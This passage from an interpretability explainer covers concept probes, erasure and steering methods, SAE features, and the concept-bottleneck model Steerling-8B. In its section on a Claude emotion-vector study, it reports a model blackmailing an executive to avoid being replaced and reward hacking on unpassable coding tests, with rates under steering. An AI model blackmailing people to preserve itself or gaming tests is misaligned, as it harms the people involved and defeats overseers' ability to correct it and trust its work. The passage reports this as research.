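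They also tried an artificial task of deciding whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, yet probes detected its presence with accuracy well above chance. A high detector score therefore shows only that the information is present. As with hierarchies, testing whether the model uses it requires changing the activations.

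### Removing the concept

One approach is to delete the concept and check whether the model gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, in five steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier for the concept, with weights w.
2. Remove the part of each activation that lies along w.
3. Fit a new classifier to the changed activations and remove its direction too. Repeat until no classifier does better than always giving the commonest label.
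4. Pass the changed activations to the rest of the model and measure its accuracy.
5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original activations and compare the damage.

The second step is orthogonal projection, the older method that PaCE was compared with:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

Erasing one concept with a correct detector can change how much of another concept the activation contains. In the earlier "cat" and "happy" example, the activation was (5, 2) and the best weights for detecting "cat" were (1, −1). Since w·h = 3 and w·w = 2, erasing "cat" gives h′ = (5, 2) − 1.5(1, −1) = (3.5, 3.5). The cat score is now 0, but "happy" lies along (1, 1), so the activation contains 3.5 units of happy instead of 2.

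Elazar and colleagues erased several grammatical properties just before BERT's output and measured how often it predicted the right word:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before | After erasing the property | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 90% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
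| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the starts and ends of phrases quite well, but erasing that information did not harm the model's performance. Across all the properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from erasing the property.

BERT may still use phrase boundaries. The researchers erased them at the end of the network, and BERT could have used them in an earlier layer. The result also depends on the task. In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict, which is why its accuracy was so high. When the researchers hid the word, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions.

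### Erasing too much

Erasure can also make a model appear to use a concept that it doesn't use. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can rely on features that are only correlated with the concept, even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

One of their experiments was about contradiction between sentences, which often comes with negative words such as "never". Suppose the first number in an activation represents negation and the second represents contradiction:

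| Text | Activation | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Negation, contradiction | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Negation, no contradiction | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| No negation, no contradiction | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| No negation, contradiction | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

Negation probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 1) are both always right. The first and third texts are only 1 unit from the boundary of the (1, 0) probe, while all four texts are 1.41 units from the boundary of the (1, 1) probe. Common training methods favour the wider gap, so they produce the weights (1, 1), which mix contradiction into the negation probe.

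A model might detect contradictions using only the second number. After a researcher erases (1, 1), this model can't classify the first and third texts, although it never used negation.

The comparison with random directions wouldn't reveal the mistake, because removing one random direction out of thousands does very little. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels for the erased property and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovered, they concluded that the model had been missing that property. This control wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because the first and third texts have different negation labels, which a retrained model could use to tell them apart.

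Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in real classifiers. They trained each one on texts in which the concept never varied, so that it could not learn to use the concept. Repeated erasure should have had no effect. Instead, it reduced the contradiction classifier to guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the erasure data. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers fell below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that all three classifiers used the erased concept.

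Newer erasure methods do less damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the BERT study with two of them. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for the rest. LEACE provably removes all the information a linear classifier could use. The table gives BERT's word accuracy after erasure, with the accuracy after removing random directions in brackets. Accuracy before erasure was 94%.

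| Method | Grammatical role | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 9% (5%) | 15% (5%) | 73% (90%) |
| Mean projection | 79% (94%) | 65% (94%) | 87% (94%) |
| LEACE | 87% (94%) | 71% (94%) | 90% (94%) |

With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the ones it found for two of the three properties. The comparison was hardly fair, though. For grammatical role, the method removed 779 directions, but BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing 779 random directions would leave almost nothing. Mean projection needed to remove only 41. With both newer methods, removing the directions they found did more damage than removing random ones for every property, which is much better evidence that BERT uses these properties to predict words.

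They don't solve the problem of correlated concepts, though. If texts with contradictions are more likely to contain negation, then evidence of contradiction is also a clue to negation, and a method that removes every linear clue to negation has to damage that evidence. The best remedy is to balance the data. If the four kinds of text in the example are equally common, the average activations with and without negation are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so mean projection removes only the first number. Kumar and colleagues also recommend running any erasure method on a classifier known not to use the concept, to check that the method does no harm.

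Erasure can also fail by removing too little of the concept. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, switched off the SAE features most associated with relations between words. The relation from a specific word to a more general one, such as "dog" to "animal", was hard to suppress because the models encoded it redundantly. If the output doesn't change after such an erasure, the model may simply still have another copy of the concept.

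### Adding the concept

The other main test is steering with the concept's direction v:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. The researcher should first predict how more of the concept would change the output, and then check whether adding v has that effect and subtracting v has the opposite effect. Adding random vectors of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model. This is a fairly weak test, since most random directions have little to do with what the model is computing. Comparing v with vectors for similar concepts is a stricter test. If the vectors for "envy", "resentment" and "sadness" all have the same effect, the result is little evidence about envy in particular.

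The strength of the push matters because a large one can produce an activation that no real text would. Suppose an envy score ranges from −2 to 6 on ordinary texts. Raising the score from 1 to 5 produces an activation the model might normally encounter, but raising it to 40 does not. At 40, the output may change because later layers have never processed anything like that activation.

A direction can also steer a model that doesn't ordinarily use it. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first rises with envy, the second is 0 for every ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. A text with 3 units of envy has the activation (3, 0). A detector with weights (1, 1) correctly scores it 3, because the second weight is multiplied by 0. Adding (1, 1) to the activation gives (4, 1), which changes the output, even though the amount of envy in an ordinary text never does.

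Erasing (1, 1) would also be misleading, because it turns (3, 0) into (1.5, −1.5) and the output changes again. The researcher can catch the mistake by using activation patching to replace the whole activation with one from a matched text without envy. This turns (3, 0) into (0, 0), and the output stays the same. This test also avoids unnatural values, because both activations come from real texts. But it can't isolate envy if the two texts differ in other ways, so it works best with minimal pairs.

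### Emotion concepts in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed causal study of a large set of named detectors. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with 171 words for emotions, including "afraid", "envious" and "worthless".

For each emotion word, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The instructions banned the word and its direct synonyms. The researchers averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token on, then averaged across the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean for all emotions. They also removed the directions that accounted for half of the variation in a set of unemotional dialogues. This is essentially difference-in-means, with the other emotions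 as negatives. The method shares HatCat's circularity because Claude supplied the examples, although the researchers checked a sample of stories for 30 of the emotions.

The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one prompt, a user says they took Tylenol, feel great and want more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, raised the "terrified" score in the later layers. The scores also predicted the tone of Claude's next reply. Scores just before the reply correlated at 0.87 with scores during it, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message.

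However, the vectors tracked the emotion most relevant to the next few words, whether it belonged to Claude, the user or a fictional character, rather than a lasting mood. The researchers also trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character felt over time, even when the character hid it. It was right 39–83% of the time on held-out dialogues. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

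To test whether the vectors affected Claude's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo ratings, as in chess. An activity's rating correlated with its "blissful" score at 0.71 and with its "hostile" score at −0.74. They then added a vector while Claude processed the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 turns an even choice into a 77% preference. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a vector's score and the ratings predicted well how adding the vector would change the ratings (r = 0.85).

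The results by layer illustrate the difference between a detector reading a concept and the model using it. The two scores predicted preferences about equally well across the layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle ones. Testing how well the scores predicted preferences would not have revealed that steering the other layers did little.

The preference test probably pushed activations too far. Its steering strength was 0.5, so the added vector was half as long as a typical activation. The "blissful" scores for the 64 activities ranged only from −0.019 to 0.038. If those scores are on the same scale, as their size suggests, the push was almost nine times the size of their whole range. At a strength of 0.3, Claude called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote cheerfully about brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud.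 Some of the change in ratings may therefore have come from Claude losing track of the activity.

The tests of misbehaviour used much weaker steering. In one, an earlier version of the model plays a company's email assistant. Its emails reveal that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, Claude has to write code that passes a set of tests, but no honest solution can pass them all. It can admit this or cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. These are the rates of blackmail, and of cheating on one task that involved adding up lists, at a strength of 0.05:

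| Behaviour | Vector | Subtracted | Unchanged | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail | Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Cheating | Desperate | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Cheating | Calm | 100% | 30% | 0% |

Across seven coding tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70% as the strength for "desperate" increased from −0.1 to 0.1. Adding "desperate" led to cheating without any obvious sign of emotion in the text, so someone reading only the output could have missed the cause.

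Disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the results, since adding a vector had the opposite effect to subtracting it, and "desperate" and "calm" also had opposite effects. Positivity or negativity alone doesn't explain the blackmail results either, because adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced the blackmail rate. Vectors for emotions that a character conceals had little or no effect on that rate. But stronger steering sometimes changed the kind of misbehaviour. With "calm" at a strength of −0.1, the model often told the whole company about the affair, which didn't count as blackmail.

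It is less certain that "desperate" is the right name for what the vector changes. The vector also made words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, and its score rose when Claude noted how much of its token budget it had used. "Urgent pressure to reach a goal" might fit as well. How pleasant an emotion is seems to explain much of the effect on preferences, so the "blissful" result may have little to do with bliss in particular.

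The vectors could have these effects without Claude feeling anything. Sofroniew and colleagues say the results don't show subjective experience, and they use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that emotion concepts influence. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that even this term may go too far, because emotions in animals also reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions. This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the evidence that the vectors change what Claude writes.

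### What to say about each result

"The model is using concept X" is a claim about a particular layer and task, and it needs several results together. The detector should pass the tests for its name. Erasing the concept, with correlated concepts balanced, should harm the task more than erasing random directions or similar concepts. Adding the direction at a natural strength should change the output as predicted, again by more than the comparison vectors do. Finally, swapping in activations from matched texts should have the expected effect. With less evidence, a weaker description is more accurate:

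| Result | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| The detector works on new texts | "X can be decoded at this layer" |
| Changing features changes only a probe's score | "These features affect the probe's reading of X" |
| Steering works, but the other tests are missing | "This direction can influence the output" |
| Erasure does harm, but correlated concepts remain possible | "The output depends on X or something correlated with it" |
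| Erasure does no harm | "There is no evidence that the model needs X at this layer" |
| All of the tests agree | "The model uses X at this layer for this task" |

Diera and Scherp follow this practice. They measured how their changes affected a probe, not the model's output, and they explicitly limit their claims to the probe.

The steering results show that a direction associated with desperation strongly influences whether Claude blackmails or cheats in these tests. Researchers would also want to erase the direction without pushing it below its normal level, and compare it with a vector for urgency, before saying that Claude ordinarily uses the concept of desperation when it decides whether to cheat. Another useful test would be to swap activations between two versions of a coding task that differ only in how desperate the situation is.

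## How much of a model do the named concepts leave out?

Even if we know that a model uses one concept, we don't know how much of its computation the whole dictionary misses. That amount is hard to define for an ordinary model because a decomposition depends on which other concepts are in the dictionary, as the "red apple" example showed. Guide Labs designed Steerling-8B so that anyone can calculate this amount for every token the model generates.

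### Concept bottlenecks

The design is based on the concept bottleneck, which Koh and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2020. The first part of the network turns the input into scores for named concepts, and the second part predicts the answer from those scores alone. A network that identifies birds might score "red breast", "hooked beak" and "webbed feet", then add up the scores using different weights for each species. One training loss measures the error in the scores against concept labels, and another measures the error in the answer.

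This works only if the list of concepts is long enough. If two species differ only in their song and the list covers only appearance, even correct scores can't distinguish them. The problem is much worse for a language model, which has to predict every kind of word. In 2024, Aya Ismail, a co-founder of Guide Labs, and colleagues extended the design to generative models and added a second set of concepts, without labels, to capture information the named ones miss.

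### Steerling-8B's three parts

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It works on blocks of 64 tokens, which start out masked, and it can fill in several at once and in any order. For each position, the transformer layers produce a final activation h of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would calculate the next word's score directly from h. Madsen and colleagues first split it into three parts:

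h = k̂ + û + ε

k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … (33,732 known concepts)

û = u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + … (101,196 unknown concepts)

ε = h − k̂ − û (the residual)

The known concepts are the entries in Atlas. Each k is a score between 0 and 1, much like a probe's, and each K is a vector the model learns for that concept. The unknown concepts have the same form but no labels. In the finished base model, only the 32 highest-scoring known concepts and the 128 highest-scoring unknown concepts contribute at each token.

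The model's score for a possible output token y is the dot product of h with that token's output vector, W. The score therefore divides in the same way:

score for y = k̂·W + û·W + ε·W

Suppose k̂ = (2, 0), û = (0.5, 1), ε = (0.5, −0.5) and W = (1, 0.5). The known concepts contribute 2, the unknown ones 1 and the residual 0.25. The total is 3.25, the same as the dot product of h = (3, 0.5) with W. The known part can be divided into one contribution for each named concept.

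The three parts always add up to h because the residual is defined as whatever the other two leave over. They would do so even if the concept vectors were random, so we learn little about the concepts from the exact sum. The useful questions are how large the residual is and whether the known part contains what its names imply.

### Keeping the parts distinct

Four losses shape the parts during training. The first is the usual language-modelling loss, for predicting the masked tokens.

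The second trains the known scores to match Atlas's labels. A label covers a whole chunk of text and doesn't mark which tokens express the concept, so the researchers calculate the probability that the concept appears at least once:

P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Here the k's are one concept's scores at successive tokens. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give P = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.78. The loss compares P with the label, as it does for a logistic probe. The loss treats every unlabelled concept as absent, so where Atlas missed a concept, training pushes the model to miss it too.

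The third loss trains the unknown part to supply what the correctly labelled known concepts would leave over:

reconstruction loss = ‖û − (h − k̂ from the labels)‖²

The fourth discourages the unknown part from repeating the known one. It sums the squared covariances between each number in k̂ and each number in û, so it is zero when no number in one part tends to rise or fall with a number in the other. It detects only linear relationships. If a number in the known part takes the values −1, 0 and 1 on three texts, and a number in the unknown part takes 1, 0 and 1, their covariance is zero even though the first determines the second.

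Madsen and colleagues also deleted some of the residual at random during training, which discouraged the model from relying on it. They raised the deletion rate from 10% to 30% for the last 150 billion of the 1.35 trillion training tokens, a stage they call mid-training.

### What each part carries

To measure how much of a prediction passes through the concepts, Madsen and colleagues use

concept contribution = (|k̂·W| + |û·W|) / (|k̂·W| + |û·W| + |ε·W|)

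In the example above, this is 3 / 3.25, or 92%. For Steerling-8B the average on new text is 87.6%, which leaves 12.4% for the residual.

The 87.6% figure combines the known and unknown parts, so it doesn't show how much the named concepts contribute. Three-quarters of the model's concepts are unknown, so the named share could be far below 87.6%. Using absolute values can also overstate the concepts' importance. If the known part contributes 5, the unknown part −5 and the residual 1, the concept contribution is 91%, even though the known and unknown parts cancel and the final score equals the residual.

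Some of the residual is there because of a choice made to save memory, not because it is hard to name. The researchers confined all 101,196 unknown vectors to a 256-dimensional space within the activation's 4,096 dimensions. In a test with a smaller model, this lowered the concept contribution from about 90% to 80%.

The number of unknown concepts is also a design choice, set at three times the number of known ones. Raising that to five times brought no measurable improvement, but this is not evidence that the model has about 135,000 concepts in total.

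After training, Guide Labs names each unknown concept by listing the output tokens its vector promotes most. One concept promotes words for "you" in six languages, another promotes numbers written as words but not as digits, and another responds to broken Unicode, the garbled characters that appear when software misreads a file. On a measure of coherence calculated from the model's vectors, the unknown concepts mostly scored 0.20–0.30 and the known ones 0.35–0.45. A language model that read the top tokens and labels rated both groups about equally crisp, at 7–8 out of 10. This method suits concepts that show up in particular words, but it would work less well for something like flattery, which can use almost any vocabulary.

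### Does the share grow with scale?

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with the same design and found that the concept contribution rose with the amount of computation used in training. They conclude that models of this kind become easier to understand as they grow.

The evidence for larger models is less clear than that. The small models with concepts span a roughly 30-fold range of computation, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much as the largest of them. The researchers fitted two curves to the small models:

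| Curve based on | Variation explained | Predicted for Steerling-8B | Actual | Limit for ever larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 50% | 91.5% | 87.6% | 100% |
| Model size and amount of text | 88% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% |

The residual eventually disappears if the first curve is right, but stays at about 14% however large the model becomes if the second is. The second curve fits the small models much better, but Steerling-8B's residual is already slightly above the curve's limit, so neither curve is a reliable guide.

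The separation between known and unknown parts raises a similar problem. Madsen and colleagues report that the overlap in Steerling-8B, as measured by the fourth loss, was 1.55, better than the 2.16 predicted by the first kind of curve. But it was worse than the 0.62 predicted by the second kind, which again fits the small models better. The overlap stayed low for the first two-thirds of the main training run, then climbed to a peak of about 2.7, and mid-training only partly reversed the increase. The concept contribution also rose during the climb, so some of the increase in overlap may have come from the two parts carrying the same information.

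### What the design costs

The fairest way to measure how much the concepts reduce performance is to train the same model with and without them. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) did this in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, at three sizes for two types of language model. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was almost the same either way, and they describe the penalty as small and fixed. The extra parameters also make up a smaller share of larger models, falling from about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters to 4% of Steerling-8B.

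Madsen and colleagues compare the full-size Steerling-8B with six open models released between 2023 and 2025, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% across seven benchmarks, while the six averaged 57.8%. It did better than Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and much worse than OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The design can therefore produce a reasonably capable model, but the models differ in training data as well as computation, so the gap doesn't measure how much the concepts reduce performance.

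The design that Ismail and colleagues described had no residual, so every prediction had to come from known and unknown concepts. Madsen and colleagues later tried versions with and without the residual in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, and they kept it. Without the residual, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation from four, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing.

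Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the model, reports a more favourable result: scores on several benchmarks fell only slightly when the company deleted the residual from the finished model. The two results are compatible, since a model trained with a residual may need it less afterwards. But multiple-choice benchmarks only require the model to rank a few answers, which is easier than writing fluent text, so a small loss of accuracy on them could accompany a larger loss elsewhere.

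### Concept leakage

Even in the known part, a concept's score may carry information that the concept's name does not imply, which is called concept leakage. Suppose a model's "sport" score is 0.9 for women's sport, 0.7 for men's sport and 0.1 for everything else. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector is always right, but the model can still use the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 in later calculations to choose between "she" and "he".

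*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it, task leakage, with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage occurs when

I(predicted score; answer) > I(true concept; answer)

Among sports texts, the true concept is always "present", so it gives no information about whether to write "she" or "he". If the two words are equally common, the concept's score gives one bit of information, which is enough to determine the right word every time. Inter-concept leakage is a second form, in which one concept's score carries extra information about another concept.

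Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the model's answers worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a classifier that correctly answers "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team within the concept "young". One way to look for leakage is to keep only the concepts that should be irrelevant to the answer. If the network can still predict the answer, those concepts must be carrying other information.

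The design of the bottleneck also affects how much extra information leaks into the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck, where 0 means none, and 0.098 for a design that represents each concept with a whole vector instead of one number. A vector has more room for extra information. A third design scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so extra information in the concepts would do little to improve its answers. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model relies on the concepts.

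*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the next step. In the "sport" example, 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1 and the leak disappears. Steerling-8B keeps its graded scores. Madsen and colleagues tried to limit leakage by training with the correct labels in place of the model's own scores, at first all the time, then half the time, and by the end of mid-training not at all.

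In a smaller model, the researchers compared cutting the labels to half with removing them all during the main training run. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each concept's top output tokens matched its name. The average rating reached about 3.7 with half of the labels kept, but stalled near 2.6 without them. So when a model depends entirely on its own scores from early on, its concepts can drift away from their names. Steerling-8B's rating was 3.77 after mid-training, so removing the labels late did no visible harm.

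That rating would not detect the "sport" leak, though, because it depends on the concept's vector, while the extra information is in the concept's score. The vector for "sport" could still promote suitable words such as "match" and "team". The independence loss would not detect the leak either, because it compares the known part with the unknown part, not with what the names mean. A user would correctly see that "sport" raised the score for "she" but would be misled about why.

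The unknown concepts may reduce this risk. If they can encode gender, the "sport" concept is less likely to encode it too. Including them could therefore make the dictionary's named concepts more trustworthy.

### Labels for SAE features

Most models have no built-in concepts, but an SAE can divide their activations in a similar way. Part of each activation goes to features with good labels, part to features that nobody can label well, and part to reconstruction error.

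An SAE can have millions of features, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. They collect passages in which a feature is active, mark the tokens where it is strongest, and ask the model for a short label describing what the marked passages have in common. They then test the label on new passages in one of two main ways. In simulation scoring, a language model uses only the label to predict how active the feature will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. In detection scoring, a language model uses the label to pick out which passages in a set activate the feature.

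A poor label can score well on both if the test passages are too easy. Suppose a feature responds only to Paris, but its label is "cities". A detection test has 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 random ones that don't, of which five mention other cities. A judge that follows the label will classify 195 of the 200 passages correctly, or 97.5%. If all the inactive passages mentioned other cities, it would classify only half correctly. Labels based on the strongest examples may also miss part of what a feature responds to, because it may respond clearly to one thing when highly active and to a jumble of others when weakly active.

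An early large test used individual neurons rather than SAE features. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 labels, about one in 300, reached a simulation score of 0.8. SAE features are generally easier to label than neurons, but the share with poor labels depends on the test and the cut-off. The AxBench results suggest that this share is substantial, because features chosen by their labels were much worse detectors than features chosen with labelled examples.

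### What SAEs fail to reconstruct

Reconstruction error can make a model's predictions much worse. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions were only about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

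Some of this error comes from giving the right features the wrong values, rather than from missing concepts. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond SAEs* with artificial activations, each the sum of about 60 vectors from a known dictionary. In one setting, a standard SAE learned vectors nearly identical to the true ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, but explained only 66% of the variation in the activations. When the researchers kept the SAE's vectors and searched for the best values for each activation separately, the figure rose to 89%, so about two-thirds of the original error was not due to missing features.

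An SAE can also explain a fair amount of the variation with the wrong features. With a true dictionary four times as large, another type of SAE explained 40% of the variation using vectors that hardly resembled the true ones, with an average similarity of 0.18. The share of variation an SAE explains is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it found the right features.

### Are the unnamed features real?

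If a feature has no good name, it may be because there is nothing there to name. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by comparing ordinary SAEs with versions in which they fixed the feature directions or the activation patterns at random. The random versions did almost as well:

| Test | Ordinary SAEs | Random versions |
|---|---|---|
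| Quality of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing a fact in the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

On artificial data, their SAEs explained 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the true features.

Madsen and colleagues cite the comparison as a reason to build concepts into a model instead of looking for them afterwards. The comparison could mean that trained features are meaningless, or that the tests are so easy that good and bad features both score well. Either way, a high labelling score is weak evidence that a feature is a real unit of the model.

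If a feature reflects something in the model, it should appear again when researchers train a second SAE on the same activations from a different random start. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only about 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE trained on Llama 3 8B did so.

Choi and colleagues think that part of the cause is the SAE's encoder, which calculates all the feature values in a single step and often gets them wrong. Training then adjusts the vectors to suit the wrong values. Their method, ConSDL, drops the encoder and works as follows:

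1. For each activation, search for the non-negative feature values that best balance a small reconstruction error against a small total.
2. Keep the features that this selects, but recalculate their values without the penalty on the total. For a single feature whose true value is 2, a penalty of 0.5 per unit would give 1.5, and this step restores it to 2.
3. Adjust the vectors to reduce the remaining error, with a penalty if two features that are active together point in very similar directions.
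4. Repeat with new activations.

ConSDL recovered the true vectors and values almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, including several in which ordinary SAEs failed. On real activations from two image models and two language models, its vectors were 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average of six kinds of SAE, and its feature values were 35.9% more consistent.

Consistency is useful evidence that a method is right, but it isn't proof, because a method that always returned the same arbitrary list of vectors would be perfectly consistent. In the artificial data, more consistent methods did recover more of the truth, with a correlation of 0.90 for the vectors. But Choi and colleagues made that data by adding up a few fixed directions, which is the structure ConSDL is designed to find. Real models may also contain other structures, such as the circle for days of the week,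 and a method could divide a circle into the same separate pieces every time.

### Protein features and a curated database

Text has no authoritative list of the concepts a feature should match. Proteins have something closer to one in Swiss-Prot, a database where experts record what is known about each protein, including which stretches of it bind to other molecules or form particular structures. Simon and Zou (2024) used Swiss-Prot in *InterPLM* to check SAE features from ESM-2, a model that learns from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text.

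The study compared the positions where each SAE feature was active with the positions that had each annotation. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched at least one annotation, and together they covered up to 143 biological concepts. In comparison, the model's individual neurons had 46 matches in the best layer, covering 15 concepts. Each SAE had about 10,000 features, though, so roughly three-quarters had no match even in the best layer.

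Some of the mismatches came from gaps in the database. One feature responded to the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. It was also strongly active on a protein with no Nudix box annotation in Swiss-Prot, which would normally count as a false alarm, but according to InterPro, another database, the protein does contain the pattern. Simon and Zou also had a language model describe features that matched no annotation, and some of the descriptions could be used to predict which other proteins would activate the features.

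The case is encouraging because the check was independent of both the SAE and the language model that wrote the descriptions. It also shows that a match rate isn't the share of features that are real, since an unmatched feature may be noise or may detect something real that the database doesn't yet include.

### Four reasons for having no name

A feature can lack a name for four quite different reasons, and each calls for a different response:

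| Reason | Evidence for it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The list is incomplete | A person can name the feature from examples, and the name predicts its activity on hard negatives | Add the concept to the dictionary |
| The feature mixes several things | Its examples fall into separate groups, each with an obvious name | Split it, for instance with a larger SAE |
| It is an artefact of the method | It doesn't recur in other training runs, and changing it affects the output no more than a random direction does | Discard it |
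| People have no such concept | It recurs, affects the output and behaves consistently on new text, but nobody can describe it | Study it further, and perhaps coin a word for it |

Steerling-8B's concept for "you" in six languages is an example of the first. Atlas didn't include it, but it is easy to describe once someone looks at it. The neuron that responded to both academic citations and Korean text is an example of the second, although it was not an SAE feature.

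The reasons can also overlap. A feature might combine a real concept that is missing from the list with noise from training, and splitting it would then produce one useful feature and one to discard. A feature that fails to recur across training runs may still represent a real concept, because a rare concept may appear in too few training texts for every run to produce a feature for it.

The fourth reason is the most interesting and the hardest to establish, since it rests on people's failure to find a name. OthelloGPT's "my stone" and "your stone" might have looked like an alien concept to researchers thinking only in terms of black and white, even though ordinary words describe it. A feature can also be obvious to a specialist and meaningless to everyone else. Most people would see only a string of letters in a Nudix box, so a researcher would need to show a feature to people from several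 fields before concluding that humans have no concept for it.

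## Can features without names be given new ones?

When a feature recurs and affects the output but has no good name, researchers can describe it at length or coin a word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for coining words in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. A new word, or neologism, could name either a machine's concept that people want to understand or a human concept that they want a machine to follow.

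### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, so a machine's notion of sentiment or of good code only partly matches the human one. Using the same word for both hides the mismatch. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that what the neuron tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet.

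They also want words at a useful level of detail. A word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table would rarely come up, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys little. "Doomscroll" is specific enough to be informative and general enough to be worth learning.

The premise is plausible, and OthelloGPT's "mine" and "yours" fit it, but the paper assumes it without testing it. One objection is that the difference will disappear as models improve. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that it will probably grow as machines become superhuman. Superhuman ability alone doesn't imply this, since a pocket calculator outperforms people at arithmetic without using any unfamiliar concepts.

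A more serious objection is that a long enough description in ordinary words can take the place of a new word. People often extend their knowledge by combining words they already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but argue that the description could be long, cumbersome and hard to combine with other words. For example, someone who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would also have trouble forming "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good case for the convenience of new words, but it doesn't establish the much stronger claim in the paper's title.

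### How to train a new word

A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. To add a word, researchers create a new token and put it into otherwise ordinary prompts. They then adjust only that token's embedding until the prompts produce the intended kind of response. The rest of the model stays fixed, so its output doesn't change when the new word is absent.

Each training example pairs a response that fits the concept with one that doesn't. Let g be the log of a response's current probability divided by its probability before training. The loss is

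loss = −log sigmoid(β[g(fits) − g(doesn't fit)]) − log sigmoid(β × g(fits))

where β is a constant. The first term falls as the gap between the two responses widens. It can fall even if both become less likely, as long as the unwanted one drops faster. This happened in early experiments, and the model's text deteriorated. The second term prevents it by rewarding an increase in the probability of the response that fits.

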